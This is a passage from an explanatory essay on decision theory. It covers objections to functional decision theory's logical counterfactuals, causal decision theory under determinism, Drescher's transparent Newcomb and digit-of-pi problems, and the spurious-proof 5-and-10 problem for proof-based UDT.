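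Yudkowsky and Soares cite the way mathematicians reason as evidence for their view. Besides the twin prime conjecture, they mention Fermat's last theorem, which is now known to be true. They say that if it were false, we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that a counterexample to the theorem would produce an elliptic curve without modularity, a property that mathematicians expected all such curves to have. Someone who knows that the theorem is true can still find this connection informative, without also concluding that 18 would equal 0 if the theorem were false.

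But Ribet's result also fits Schwarz's description, because it became a step in a proof by contradiction, which Andrew Wiles completed by showing that the curves in question are all modular. The example shows that people can stop at an informative consequence of an impossible supposition, but it doesn't show how a program could decide where to stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function returned something else. People are fairly good at noticing when somebody is predicting them and working out the implications. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. People's skill at such reasoning is some evidence that a workable method exists, but they may not be supposing anything impossible. A shopkeeper who wonders how a rival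 would have reacted to her being more stubborn is imagining a different person, who could have existed.

Schwarz's second objection is that the agent's probabilities become incoherent when she supposes that her function returns Defect. She presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that it returns Cooperate. She is then certain of the axioms and also certain that something they imply is false, which violates the rule that a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it.

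Yudkowsky and Soares answer this with their account of hypotheticals. They describe a hypothetical as a tool that an agent builds from her beliefs, like notes on scratch paper, and deny that it is itself a belief. An engineer may draw a bridge as a line without believing that it has no width. Similarly, an agent can consider what would happen if her function returned Defect without coming to believe that it does.

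The probabilities in a small graph can also remain coherent relative to the graph's relations. For example, after an intervention sets the product node to 669,168, both screens show that number with probability 1, and every other combination has probability 0. These probabilities become incoherent only if someone adds the axioms of arithmetic and the steps that lead from them to 669,186. Leaving those out is sensible, but a full theory would have to specify what else to leave out.

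The comparison with scratch paper is less help in defending Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that James Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT as well as CDT. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. Schwarz replies that it requires coherent probabilities under each supposition, whether or not we call them beliefs. It also requires that an agent who supposes an act be certain, within the supposition, that she performs it. FDT can violate this second requirement in cases of blackmail. If a blackmailer writes only to people who will pay, then supposing that the agent's function refuses means supposing that she never gets a letter, and so never refuses anyone.

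The third objection is that the supposition isn't tied to a particular place or time. Philosophers have reasonable accounts of what it means to suppose that a particular match had been struck on a particular evening, but the claim that a function returns a certain output applies wherever and whenever anything computes it. Yudkowsky and Soares embrace this generality. In their terms, a follower of FDT intervenes on a type of act instead of a single instance.

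Schwarz asks what happens to the function's outputs in other problems when we suppose that its output in one problem is different. Suppose the agent lost a wallet this morning, and another follower of FDT found it and kept the $20 inside. This afternoon the agent can spend $1 on a stranger's bus fare. She cares only about her own money, and nobody will learn what she does. If supposing that FDT recommends paying the fare also means supposing that it recommends returning wallets, she will expect to be $19 better off by paying. She would then be paying the fare because of the advantages of returning wallets, which is a different act in a different problem.

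The FDT formula avoids this mistake by specifying the function together with its inputs. Each problem therefore has its own node, and intervening on the bus-fare node doesn't change the wallet node unless an arrow connects them. The node's effects on several planets pose no formal difficulty either, because Pearl's rules don't limit how far apart a node's effects can be. But some outputs ought to change together. If two problems differ only in the colour of the boxes, it would be strange to suppose that the function one-boxes when they are red and two-boxes when they are blue. Yudkowsky and Soares left open whether to draw an arrow between two such nodes, and Schwarz's objection shows that the answer affects the theory's advice.

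### Supposing something possible instead

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in her present problem. Such agents could exist, even if they don't follow FDT, so the supposition is consistent.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, FDT′, in their paper. The agent asks what would happen if she used another function, rather than what would happen if her own function returned something else. She works out how well she would do with each function on a list, then does what the best one recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied her actual function, which isn't on the list. If she imagines using another function and leaves the prediction unchanged, she gets the same advice as a follower of CDT. To make the prediction match,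 she has to imagine that the predictor forecasts her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which is the impossible supposition again.

The objection is sound only if we hold fixed which function the predictor studied. Schwarz could say that if the agent had been a different kind of agent from birth, the predictor would have studied that agent and predicted her choice correctly. This is consistent and leads her to take one box. It works because the predictor gets his information from her, so it doesn't work for two strangers whose programs happen to be identical because two engineers independently found the best design. If one stranger had been a different kind of agent, the other would have been the same. FDT's advice to cooperate in such a case depends on supposing something about the function itself.

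A related idea, policy-dependent source code, can be illustrated with a robot that reads its own program, A, which makes it choose X. The robot later asks what would have happened if it had chosen Y after reading A. Under this idea, if the robot had chosen Y, its program would have been a different one, B, and it would have read B instead. There is then no need to imagine A returning Y. The drawback is that the robot's choice now seems to affect the past, since somebody must have written B instead of A and had a reason to.

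That reason can distort the decision. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that the left-hand path pays $2 and the right-hand path $1. To suppose that it goes right, it has to imagine a program that would go right despite this experience, and then ask why anyone would write one. Perhaps the programmer knew that today there was $100 on the right. If the robot gives this explanation a probability of 10 per cent, it values going right at 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1 = $10.90, which is more than $2, so it goes right and collects $1. This is the same mistake as taking a $1 bill because people who do so usually have a good reason. A defender can answer that it is even stranger to imagine a money-maximising program choosing the worse path. Even if that is true, a less strange explanation of the choice is not necessarily a better guide to its consequences.

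Another way to avoid reasoning about impossibilities is to rely on the agent's ignorance. Counterfactual nonrealists deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if a deterministic agent had acted otherwise. But before she decides, she doesn't know what she will do, so she can use plain conditionals such as "if I cooperate, my copy cooperates" and pick the act with the best guaranteed result. Afterwards she knows which act she performed, and every conditional about the other act becomes vacuously true. This approach has the advantage of using only classical logic, but an observer with a faster computer, who already knows the agent's act, can't use it to say whether she chose well. It also causes problems for an agent who learns too early what she will do.

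*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes that an agent that knows too much should pretend to know less. It observes that someone with complete information about an agent and its surroundings can find only one consistent course of events, which leaves nothing to choose between. To get a real decision problem, she has to erase facts about the agent until several consistent possibilities remain, and then pick the best one. In the game with a copy, she could forget what the program returns but remember that both players run it. This leaves two possibilities, with payoffs of 2 and 1, and the players act alike in both.

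It is hard to know how much to forget. The person with the calculators can imagine either product if she forgets the result of the multiplication. But if she remembers that 8 × 7 = 56, she can still tell that the product doesn't end in 8, so she must forget that fact too, along with anything else from which she could recover it. She may keep her check by casting out nines, because both candidates pass it. An agent imagining different acts can also forget too much. In one example, an agent who takes one box will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent who takes two will choose between nothing and $10,000,000. If she has forgotten that she prefers more money to less, she can't tell what taking two boxes is worth. The suggested remedy is to compare policies that cover both choices, so that each has a definite result.

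*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes its method as still informal and does not specify the similarities between the imagined function and the real one. It concludes that there is no decision problem unless some facts can be erased to leave consistent alternatives. The approach does at least explain why the calculator case seemed so easy at first, since the observer did not yet know the product and so had nothing to forget.

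### A broken law or a different past

CDT faces such difficulties too if the laws of nature are deterministic. A follower of CDT supposes only that her hand had moved differently, which is possible in itself. But under determinism, the laws and the state of the world long ago together settle how her hand will move. She can't change the past or the laws, so by causal reasoning she should hold both fixed. If she does so and also supposes a different movement, she gets a contradiction. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz explains that facts outside an agent's causal control may logically imply what she does, even though what she does seems to be within her control.

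Arif Ahmed turns this into an argument against CDT in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Billy writes a proposition P on a slip of paper and offers Suzie a choice of two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Suzie wins $10 | Suzie loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Suzie wins $1 | Suzie loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie will now take Bet 2. She believes the laws are deterministic. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that she should take Bet 2.

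A follower of CDT reasons that nothing she does now can affect the distant past. If p is her probability for P, her expected winnings in dollars are:

- for Bet 1, 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- for Bet 2, p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 for every value of p, so she takes it and loses $1. The calculation has the same form as the dominance argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

Ahmed relies on Lewis's account of which worlds are nearest. On this account, if Suzie had acted otherwise, the past would have been the same until just before her choice, when a small "miracle" would have broken the actual laws. Perhaps a neuron would have fired that in fact did not. Cian Dorr recommends instead keeping the laws and supposing that the past was different all the way back. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* presents this choice between a broken law and a changed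 past as a source of counterexamples to classic CDT.

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, wants to keep both. He begins with four plausible claims about an agent in a deterministic world. If she had chosen differently:

- no law would have been broken
- the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same
- something would have been different
- anything guaranteed by two things that would have been the case would also have been the case.

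The four claims are inconsistent, because the laws and the initial conditions together guarantee everything that actually happens. Gallow gives up the last. His counterfactuals come from causal models like Pearl's. A model of Suzie's choice might have one variable for her bet, another for whether a law is broken, and a third for her winnings. The model has no arrow from her bet to the laws, so setting her bet by hand leaves the laws intact. A second model gives the same result for the initial conditions.

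He tests this on two bets adapted from Ahmed's. In both, the agent chooses between a safe bet and a long shot. For the first, she is certain that no law is ever broken. The safe bet pays $10 if she is right and nothing otherwise, while the long shot pays $1 if she is right and $11 otherwise. The second pays the same amounts according to whether the initial conditions were a certain way, c, and she is certain that they were. She should obviously take the safe bet both times. Here is what CDT recommends, with what she will actually receive:

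| When supposing a different act, she keeps | Ahmed's bet | Bet on the laws holding | Bet on the initial conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| the past, and breaks a law | Bet 1: −$1 | long shot: $1 | safe bet: $10 |
| the laws, and changes the past | Bet 2: $1 | safe bet: $10 | long shot: $1 |
| both | Bet 1: −$1 | safe bet: $10 | safe bet: $10 |

The long shot in the first row looks $1 better to her than the safe bet, whichever she expects to take. If she expects to take the safe bet, she expects $10 from it but thinks the long shot would have paid $11, because her taking it would have required a miracle. If she expects to take the long shot, she expects $1 from it and thinks the safe bet would have paid nothing.

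Gallow's approach handles both of his own bets. It doesn't seem to help with Ahmed's original, where Bet 1 looks better because the past is held fixed. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz says he is not convinced by the theory. Yet Gallow, a defender of CDT, accepts a drawback that Schwarz thought too serious in FDT. In both theories, an agent who supposes a different act accepts some claims without accepting everything that they jointly imply. Gallow's agent, however, supposes an act that could have happened under other laws or after another past, whereas FDT's agent supposes that her function returns a different output, which it does in no possible world.

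Some causal theorists see nothing wrong with Bet 1. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz says that his own intuition, so far as he has one, favours the causal choice in Ahmed's case about the past. He is more troubled by a case about the laws, which Adam Elga also discusses in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. An agent can affirm or deny that certain deterministic laws, such as Newton's, hold without exception. Her evidence favours the laws, and she wants only to say something true. If the laws hold and she affirms them, she speaks truly, but on Lewis's account a denial would also have been true, because it would have taken a miracle. If they hold and she denies them, she speaks falsely, but an affirmation would also have been false, for the same reason. If they don't hold, only a denial is true. Denying them therefore never does worse and sometimes does better.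 Williamson and Sandgren (2021) complain in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that under CDT she should deny Newtonian physics however confident of it she is.

They blame the standard account of counterfactuals, on which deterministic laws would fail if anybody did anything different. Schwarz notes that they develop a response he had suggested, which uses impossible worlds and has its own drawbacks. So a defender of CDT who wants to keep the laws and the past fixed may need the same device as a defender of FDT.

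The same two philosophers had earlier tried to repair CDT without changing its counterfactuals. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, imagine Simone, who is 99 per cent sure of a proposition H about the past. A bet on H wins her a $10,000 car if H is true and costs her $10 if it is false. But she knows that H, together with the laws, determines that she will not bet. By the usual causal calculation, betting is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, yet if she does bet, H is false and she loses $10.

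Sandgren and Williamson accept that Simone would win a car if H were true and she bet, but they regard this as irrelevant to her decision because she knows that winning would break the laws. Under their Selective Causal Decision Theory, an agent sets aside any outcome that she knows would break a law, then adjusts her probabilities for the remaining outcomes and calculates expected utility as usual. Betting is now worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0, so Simone refuses. In Ahmed's problem, Suzie compares a certain loss of $1 from Bet 1 with a certain gain of $1 from Bet 2, and takes Bet 2.

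This does not stop people who believe in determinism from making ordinary choices. A gambler may know that some result of a spin would break the laws, but she doesn't know which one, so she sets nothing aside. The usual version of Newcomb's problem is also unaffected, because the predictor is sometimes wrong and taking both boxes remains the better act by causal standards. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the theory can recommend two-boxing in every version. An infallible predictor who worked from the past and the laws seems to be a hard case. The agent would have to set aside the possibility that the opaque box is empty if she takes only that box, and the possibility that it is full if she takes both, so she would be comparing $1,000,000 with $1,000. Boris Kment, in *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), holds that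 whether an agent should follow EDT or CDT depends on whether she believes that facts she can't affect determine her act.

Selective CDT also seems to recommend cooperating with an identical deterministic copy. If the agent knows that the two programs cannot differ without breaking a law of nature, she sets aside the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. She then compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection. She reaches FDT's answer without supposing anything impossible, but only while she does not know her own output. Once she has computed it, every outcome of the other act would break a law, and Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes that act because it has no outcomes left to weigh.

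## A full box and an unknown digit

An agent who has already computed her own output may have no alternatives left to compare, and seeing too much of her surroundings can cause similar trouble. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Drescher presented in his 2006 book *Good and Real*, the agent can see into both boxes. One holds $1,000 and the other holds $1,000,000. The predictor put the $1,000,000 there because he expected her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If he had expected her to take both, he would have left the second box empty. She must decide whether to take the extra $1,000.

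In his forum comments, collected in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, Drescher explains that the predictor simulates what the agent would do if she saw the million in the large box, and fills the box if the simulated agent takes only that box. Suppose an agent would take both boxes if she saw the million, but only the large box if she found it empty. The predictor leaves the large box empty, and she takes only that box. His prediction is still correct, because it was about what she would do if the box were full.

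A follower of CDT who sees the million takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. So does a follower of EDT, because she already knows that the box is full and her act can bring no further news about it. A follower of FDT takes one box. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain, she does not respond to the sight of the money by raising the probability of a full box to 1. Instead, she intervenes on a different node, the one for her function's output when its input is "full". If that output were "both", the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, and an agent who takes both boxes if the large one is empty, the expected payoffs are:

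- for one box, 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- for both boxes, 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold here, because she would take one box if she couldn't see inside. They also compare the problem with Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is good at detecting lies will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once there, she has nothing to gain by paying. The two problems have the same structure, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Schwarz accepts that most people who take one box leave with $1 million and most who take both leave with $1,000, but he thinks taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more.

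*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* advises forgetting inconvenient facts, but this is hard to apply here because the agent would have to forget that she has seen the million. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* says that this step "always felt kind of shaky" and looks for a better way to describe it.

### Adding a digit of π

In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher adds a digit of π to the transparent boxes. The predictor is now infallible, and he also computes some very remote digit. There are two claims to consider:

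- D: the agent takes one box if she sees the million.
- E: the digit is zero.

The predictor fills the large box if exactly one of these claims is true. The agent knows this rule and knows which digit he computed, but she can't compute it herself, so she gives E a probability of 0.1. If she takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty, her two policies pay as follows:

| When she sees the million, she takes | Digit is not zero (0.9) | Digit is zero (0.1) |
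|---|---|---|
| one box | full: $1,000,000 | empty: $1,000 |
| both boxes | empty: $1,000 | full: $1,001,000 |

Taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100 on average. Taking both is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

Timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, gave the wrong advice. An agent who follows it sets the output of her own computation and changes everything that depends on that output. Drescher had asked what "depends" meant when one computation depends on another. Yudkowsky answered that the second depends on the first if supposing various outputs for the first lets us infer something new about the output of the second. By this definition, the predictor's simulation depends on the agent's computation, as it should. But an agent who has seen the million can also reason as follows:

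1. The box is full, so exactly one of D and E is true.
2. If I take one box, D is true. E is then false, so the digit is not zero, and I get $1,000,000.
3. If I take both boxes, D is false. E is then true, so the digit is zero. The box is still full, and I get $1,001,000.

The digit therefore counts as depending on her choice, and she takes both boxes. Her inferences are valid. An observer who saw her look at the million and take both boxes should conclude that the digit was zero. But she is wrong to treat the digit as a consequence of her choice, because the digit would have been the same whatever she did.

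Drescher gave his agent a strong wish for the digit to be zero, which Wei Dai modelled as a bonus of $1 billion. The digit is zero one time in ten under either policy, so the bonus adds $100 million to both averages, and taking one box is still better by $799,100. The wish makes the mistake more tempting, because the mistaken reasoning above implies that the agent can secure the billion just by taking a second box.

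Drescher defended taking one box by imagining many agents with different digits. About 900 out of 1,000 agents who would take one box see the million, compared with only about 100 out of 1,000 who would take both. A commenter objected that those 100 all have a digit of zero and get the million, so an agent who can already see the money seems able to choose to be one of them. Drescher replied that she can't if the box would probably have been empty had she taken both, even though she can see that it is full. The commenter still saw a difference from the original transparent problem, where nobody who takes both boxes ever sees a million if the predictor is infallible. In this version some people do, and they get the most money. But they each leave with only $1,000 more than the successful one-boxers, and the objection leaves out the other 900 or so two-boxers, who found the box empty.

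### What to hold fixed

Any two of the claims D, E and "the box is full" determine the third. If we suppose that D were different, we can change either the contents of the box or the digit, and keep the other fixed. Both options are consistent with the predictor's rule, so an agent can't learn from the rule alone that she needs to change the contents.

XOR blackmail has the same structure, with termites in place of the digit and the letter in place of the full box. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse to pay because their graphs contain no arrow from the agent's decision to the termites. That reasoning is harder to justify in Drescher's problem because the agent's output and the digit are both results of fixed computations, and Yudkowsky conceded that changing either one makes the model equally inconsistent.

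An agent can make the same kind of mistake without a predictor. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) discusses Drescher's example of an agent who can choose among seven acts worth 1 to 7. She works out that the seventh is worth 7 and then considers the sixth, which is in fact worth 6. She reasons, "I always choose the best act, so if I chose the sixth, it would have to be worth at least 7." TDT avoids this error by cutting the link between the supposed output and the reasons that would normally produce it. Drescher replied that the example shows why any theory has to specify what to hold fixed, and that different specifications give different senses of "if". Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, reaches the related conclusion that some puzzles about agents who know the consequences of their choices in advance are problems for theories of supposition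 rather than for CDT.

Yudkowsky also described an agent who must pick red or green, and who learns that a simulation of her, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and was shot. Whichever colour she leans towards, she infers that the other is right. The right colour ought to be a fixed background fact, but her estimate of it changes whenever her intention does. Yudkowsky called the problem unsolvable. Drescher thought the two colours were equally bad on the available information, so she might as well toss a coin.

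### An order among mathematical facts

Yudkowsky suggested two ways to repair TDT. One was to work out which mathematical facts make others true and draw arrows from the former to the latter. "Exactly one of D and E is true" would then be downstream of both D and E. If the agent supposed a different D, this combined fact would change but the digit would not.

Drescher asked what the arrows would stand for. If they stood for logical inference, it was unclear why the graph would have no loops, as Pearl's method requires. If they stood for something else, he doubted that mathematical causation was coherent. Another commenter added that a graph of entailments would be full of loops and, for most interesting theories, infinite, and that there would be no satisfactory way to define an intervention on it.

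Drescher also wondered why an agent who could answer such questions would need the rest of TDT, since she could just ask whether taking one box would lead to a million dollars. Dai said that this was basically his own approach in UDT. He wrote Drescher's problem as a single program that computes the digit, runs the predictor on the agent's code, fills the box and then calls the same code to make the choice. The agent compares the average payoffs of different versions of her code, without taking her observation into account, and finds that the best version takes one box.

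Drescher found this elegant but thought that it assumed the answer. Suppose that in a second program, the predictor examines a separate piece of code that always returns what the agent's code in fact returns. Everything that actually happens is the same in both programs. But in the second, changing the agent's code doesn't change the prediction, so she should take both boxes, as a follower of CDT would. Drescher agreed that Dai's program was the right one and wanted to know why. Dai answered that a real agent would consider all possible world programs and use her memories and observations to find the ones that call her code. That helps only if she can already tell which pieces of code count as hers. A commenter suggested that if two faithful translations of the problem lead to different choices, the problem must be underspecified. Drescher replied that the physical facts were fully specified,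 and that a decision theory is supposed to work out what would follow from a different choice.

### Facts learned by looking

Yudkowsky preferred his other suggestion, to treat mathematical facts learned by observation differently from those learned by reasoning. The agent knows only from seeing the money that exactly one of D and E is true, so she should represent what she saw as a physical node with arrows from D and E. If she supposes that D is false, she recomputes the contents of the box and leaves the digit unchanged.

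The agent also has to decide what probability to give the digit. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, she concludes on seeing the million that the digit is zero. When she then supposes that she takes one box, D and E are both true and the box is empty, so taking both still looks better. An agent who is certain that she will take one box concludes that the digit is not zero, and by similar reasoning stays with one box. Each agent does what she expected to do, but the first earns only $101,000 on average. To correct her reasoning, it isn't enough to redraw the arrows. She also needs to use the probability of 0.1 that she had before she looked, as in the FDT formula. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes that TDT without this feature gets the highest score with ordinary transparent boxes but not on all problems of this kind. A later section discusses choosing from an earlier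 state of knowledge.

Drescher's main objection was that we can't clearly separate reasoning from observation. Suppose the agent gives a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover and reads on a printout that it is true. She has learned a mathematical result by looking at a piece of paper. If she must treat it as an observation, she can't use information that she needs. For example, the prover might show that her opponent's program, though written differently, always returns the same output as hers. If she couldn't use this to link their choices, she would defect against what is in effect her copy.

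If she may treat the printout as mathematics, the original problem returns. Suppose the predictor simulates the universe from its laws and initial conditions, proves that they lead to a million dollars in the box, and tells her about the proof while her eyes are closed. She now knows by mathematics what she would otherwise have learned by looking, and can again infer that the digit depends on her choice. Drescher added that we could regard the universe as a computer working out its own consequences, in which case all observation is mathematical reasoning.

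Yudkowsky then proposed that if someone had to finish computing the agent's decision to produce her evidence, she should place that evidence downstream of the decision. Without this rule, he noted, her decision would appear to control unrelated things such as the weather. For example, someone could compute her choice, look out of the window and report that either she takes one box or it is raining, but not both. The rule also explains why she shouldn't cooperate merely because someone has checked that her move matches a piece of paper reading "Defect".

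This rule seems to answer the example of the theorem prover. A prover can show that two programs always agree without finding out what either returns, so the agent can use that result to link them. A simulation of the universe that reaches the full box has to work out her choice first, so its result is downstream of that choice. But Drescher pointed out that the rule was circular, because it tells the agent how to treat facts that depend on her decision, and he had asked Yudkowsky to define "depends". Yudkowsky admitted that the rule looked somewhat ad hoc and hoped it was a special case of something more elegant.

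A simpler rule would forbid the agent to infer one mathematical fact from another by way of a physical one. A commenter answered this with a game in which she picks a number C from 0, 1 and 2, and a hidden computation has produced a number E from the same three. She receives $1, $10 or $100 according to whether the remainder of E + C on division by 3 is 0, 1 or 2. A display shows the remainder of E minus her predicted choice. If she ignores the display and regards the values of E as equally likely, she expects $37. But if she always picks the number after the one displayed, with 0 following 2, she wins $100 every time:

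| Hidden number | Display | Her choice | Sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If she sees a 0, she gets the right answer by using the forbidden inference. Picking 0, 1 or 2 would imply that the hidden number is the same, with payoffs of $1, $100 and $10 respectively. The same kind of inference leads to the wrong answer in Drescher's problem. Her policy in this game succeeds for every value of the hidden number, whereas taking both boxes in Drescher's problem succeeds only if the digit is zero. She can therefore get the right answer in both cases by comparing whole policies with the hidden number held fixed, but only if she knows that this is what to hold fixed.

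Later work had not supplied a general way to decide this by 2017. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* had already listed computations that depend on other computations as a gap in TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that would suppose one mathematical claim, such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", and return the probability of another, such as the Riemann hypothesis. They wrote that it was not clear how to define one, so their formula takes the graph as given. In Drescher's problem, the formula can recommend taking one box only after somebody has drawn arrows from D and E to the box and left out any arrow between D and E. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* noted in 2023 that followers of FDT still needed a general theory of such arrows.

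## Five dollars or ten

An agent that follows FDT needs a graph, with arrows between logical nodes that somebody has to draw, but an agent that searches for proofs can do without one. It has its own code and a program that describes its surroundings, and it looks for proofs about what that program returns if its own code returns a given act. Vladimir Slepnev proposed such an agent in 2010 in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, building on ideas from Vladimir Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky. Soares and Fallenstein describe a later version called proof-based UDT.

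Call the agent's program A and its surroundings E. When E runs, it calls A, works out what follows from A's act, and returns an outcome. Proof-based UDT chooses an act as follows:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and list the possible acts.
2. Start with the best outcome. For each act in turn, ask whether PA proves "if A returns this act, E returns this outcome".
3. Return the first act for which PA proves it.
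4. If there is no such act, go on to the next outcome. If no outcomes are left, return the first act on the list.

In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, the agent's possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The algorithm first checks whether PA proves "if I cooperate, I get 3". It does not, because the copy would cooperate too and the payoff would be 2. Nor does PA prove "if I defect, I get 3", because the copy would also defect. The algorithm then tries 2 and finds a proof of "if I cooperate, I get 2", so it cooperates.

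The opponent's code is part of E, so if PA can prove that this code always returns what A returns, the proof about the payoff can use that fact. Nobody has to tell the agent that its opponent is a copy, and renaming a variable in the copy makes no difference.

The longer version of Soares and Fallenstein's paper applies the algorithm to blackmail. A researcher who has the agent's code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She releases it only if she can tell from the code that the agent will pay. The best outcome for the agent is to lose nothing. PA proves that refusing leads to this outcome, but not that paying does, since she would blackmail an agent that pays. The agent therefore refuses.

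### How the agent comes to take five

These proofs use the conditionals of classical logic, so every conditional about an act that the agent does not perform is true, including the absurd ones. The algorithm gives sensible answers only if PA cannot prove the absurd ones.

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can fail when an agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent and its surroundings are these two programs:

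```
agent:
    search for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if the agent takes five, it gets x,
         and if the agent takes ten, it gets y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x greater than y, take five
    otherwise, take ten

surroundings:
    pay the agent whatever it takes
```

The agent always takes five dollars if it searches for long enough, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take ten.

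The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955: if PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S", then PA proves S. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes "if S is provable in PA, then S" for every sentence S, yet PA can prove this only for the sentences that it proves anyway. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If S is "0 = 1", then "if S is provable in PA, then S" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA proves that claim, it also proves that 0 = 1.

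We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves "if S is provable, then S", and add "not S" to its axioms. The enlarged theory proves that PA does not prove S. It also proves that if PA does not prove S, then adding "not S" to PA causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do that. So "not S" contradicts PA, and PA therefore proves S.

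Now let P be the sentence "if the agent takes five, it gets $5, and if the agent takes ten, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of P, unless it has already found a similar proof in favour of five.
3. Either way, the agent takes five.
4. Its surroundings pay it $5, so the first half of P is true.
5. It does not take ten, so the second half of P is true, because its "if" part is false.
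6. Therefore P is true.
7. Lines 1 to 6 rely only on the two programs and ordinary logic, so PA can reproduce them. PA therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
9. The agent finds a proof and takes five.

Line 2 assumes an unlimited search. If the search is limited but long enough, a version of Löb's theorem about proofs of bounded length gives the same result.

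P is true, so PA has not proved anything false. The agent takes the five because it has proved that it would get nothing if it took the ten, and it can prove this only because it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent can't correct its choice by thinking for longer, because it will never find a proof that P is false.

### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes ten by default and five only if it finds a proof. A more symmetric agent would look for a proof of each act's value and take the act with the higher value. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) shows that this agent can also take five if it knows the order of its own search. Suppose that for five, it first looks for a proof that the payoff is $5, and for ten, it first looks for a proof that the payoff is $0. The following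 argument then works in PA. If the agent provably does not take ten, then "if it takes ten, it gets $0" is also provable. The agent will find that proof before it looks for one that ten pays $10, compare $5 with $0, and not take ten. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take ten.

The argument depends on the order of the search, because the agent has to know that it will find this proof before the non-spurious one, not just that this proof exists. If a proof's existence always implied that the agent would find it first, PA could prove in the same way that the agent takes ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

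One possible remedy is to have the agent look for short proofs first. In this example it would then take the ten dollars, because the honest proofs follow directly from the code for its surroundings. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone could rewrite that code to do the same thing in a far more complicated way. The honest proofs would become long, while a spurious proof could stay short by bypassing the complicated code. The agent's choice would then depend on how the code was written, even though the code's behaviour was the same.

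### A program that always plays Low

The same weakness can affect proof-based UDT when it evaluates another program. In the first section, it recommended Med for Soares and Fallenstein's program that always returns Low, although High was worth more. It tried Med first, and because PA proves that the program never returns Med, it found a spurious proof that Med leads to the best outcome.

If High comes first on the list, the algorithm recommends High, but only by luck. If we swapped the values of High and Med, it would still recommend High.

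Soares and Fallenstein ask whether such a program is an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would be one. If the program is not an agent, perhaps we shouldn't expect an answer to what would happen if it chose High. But people who compare programs ask such questions all the time, and they can easily answer them by replacing the program with one that returns High and seeing what happens.

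Benson-Tilsen considers a similar method for agents, in which the agent looks for proofs about what the environment would return if another program took its place. This gives the right answer whenever the environment responds only to the agent's act, as in the choice between five and ten dollars. It fails when the environment contains a separate copy of the agent, because replacing the agent leaves the copy unchanged. An agent using this method would therefore defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Benson-Tilsen studies proofs about the agent's own output instead because he wants to understand agents that can recognise their copies by deduction.

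### Searching from best to worst

Proof-based UDT does better when it evaluates itself, because it tries outcomes from best to worst. Suppose PA proves that the algorithm will not return some act X.

1. PA then also proves "if the algorithm returns X, the best outcome follows", since anything follows from a false supposition.
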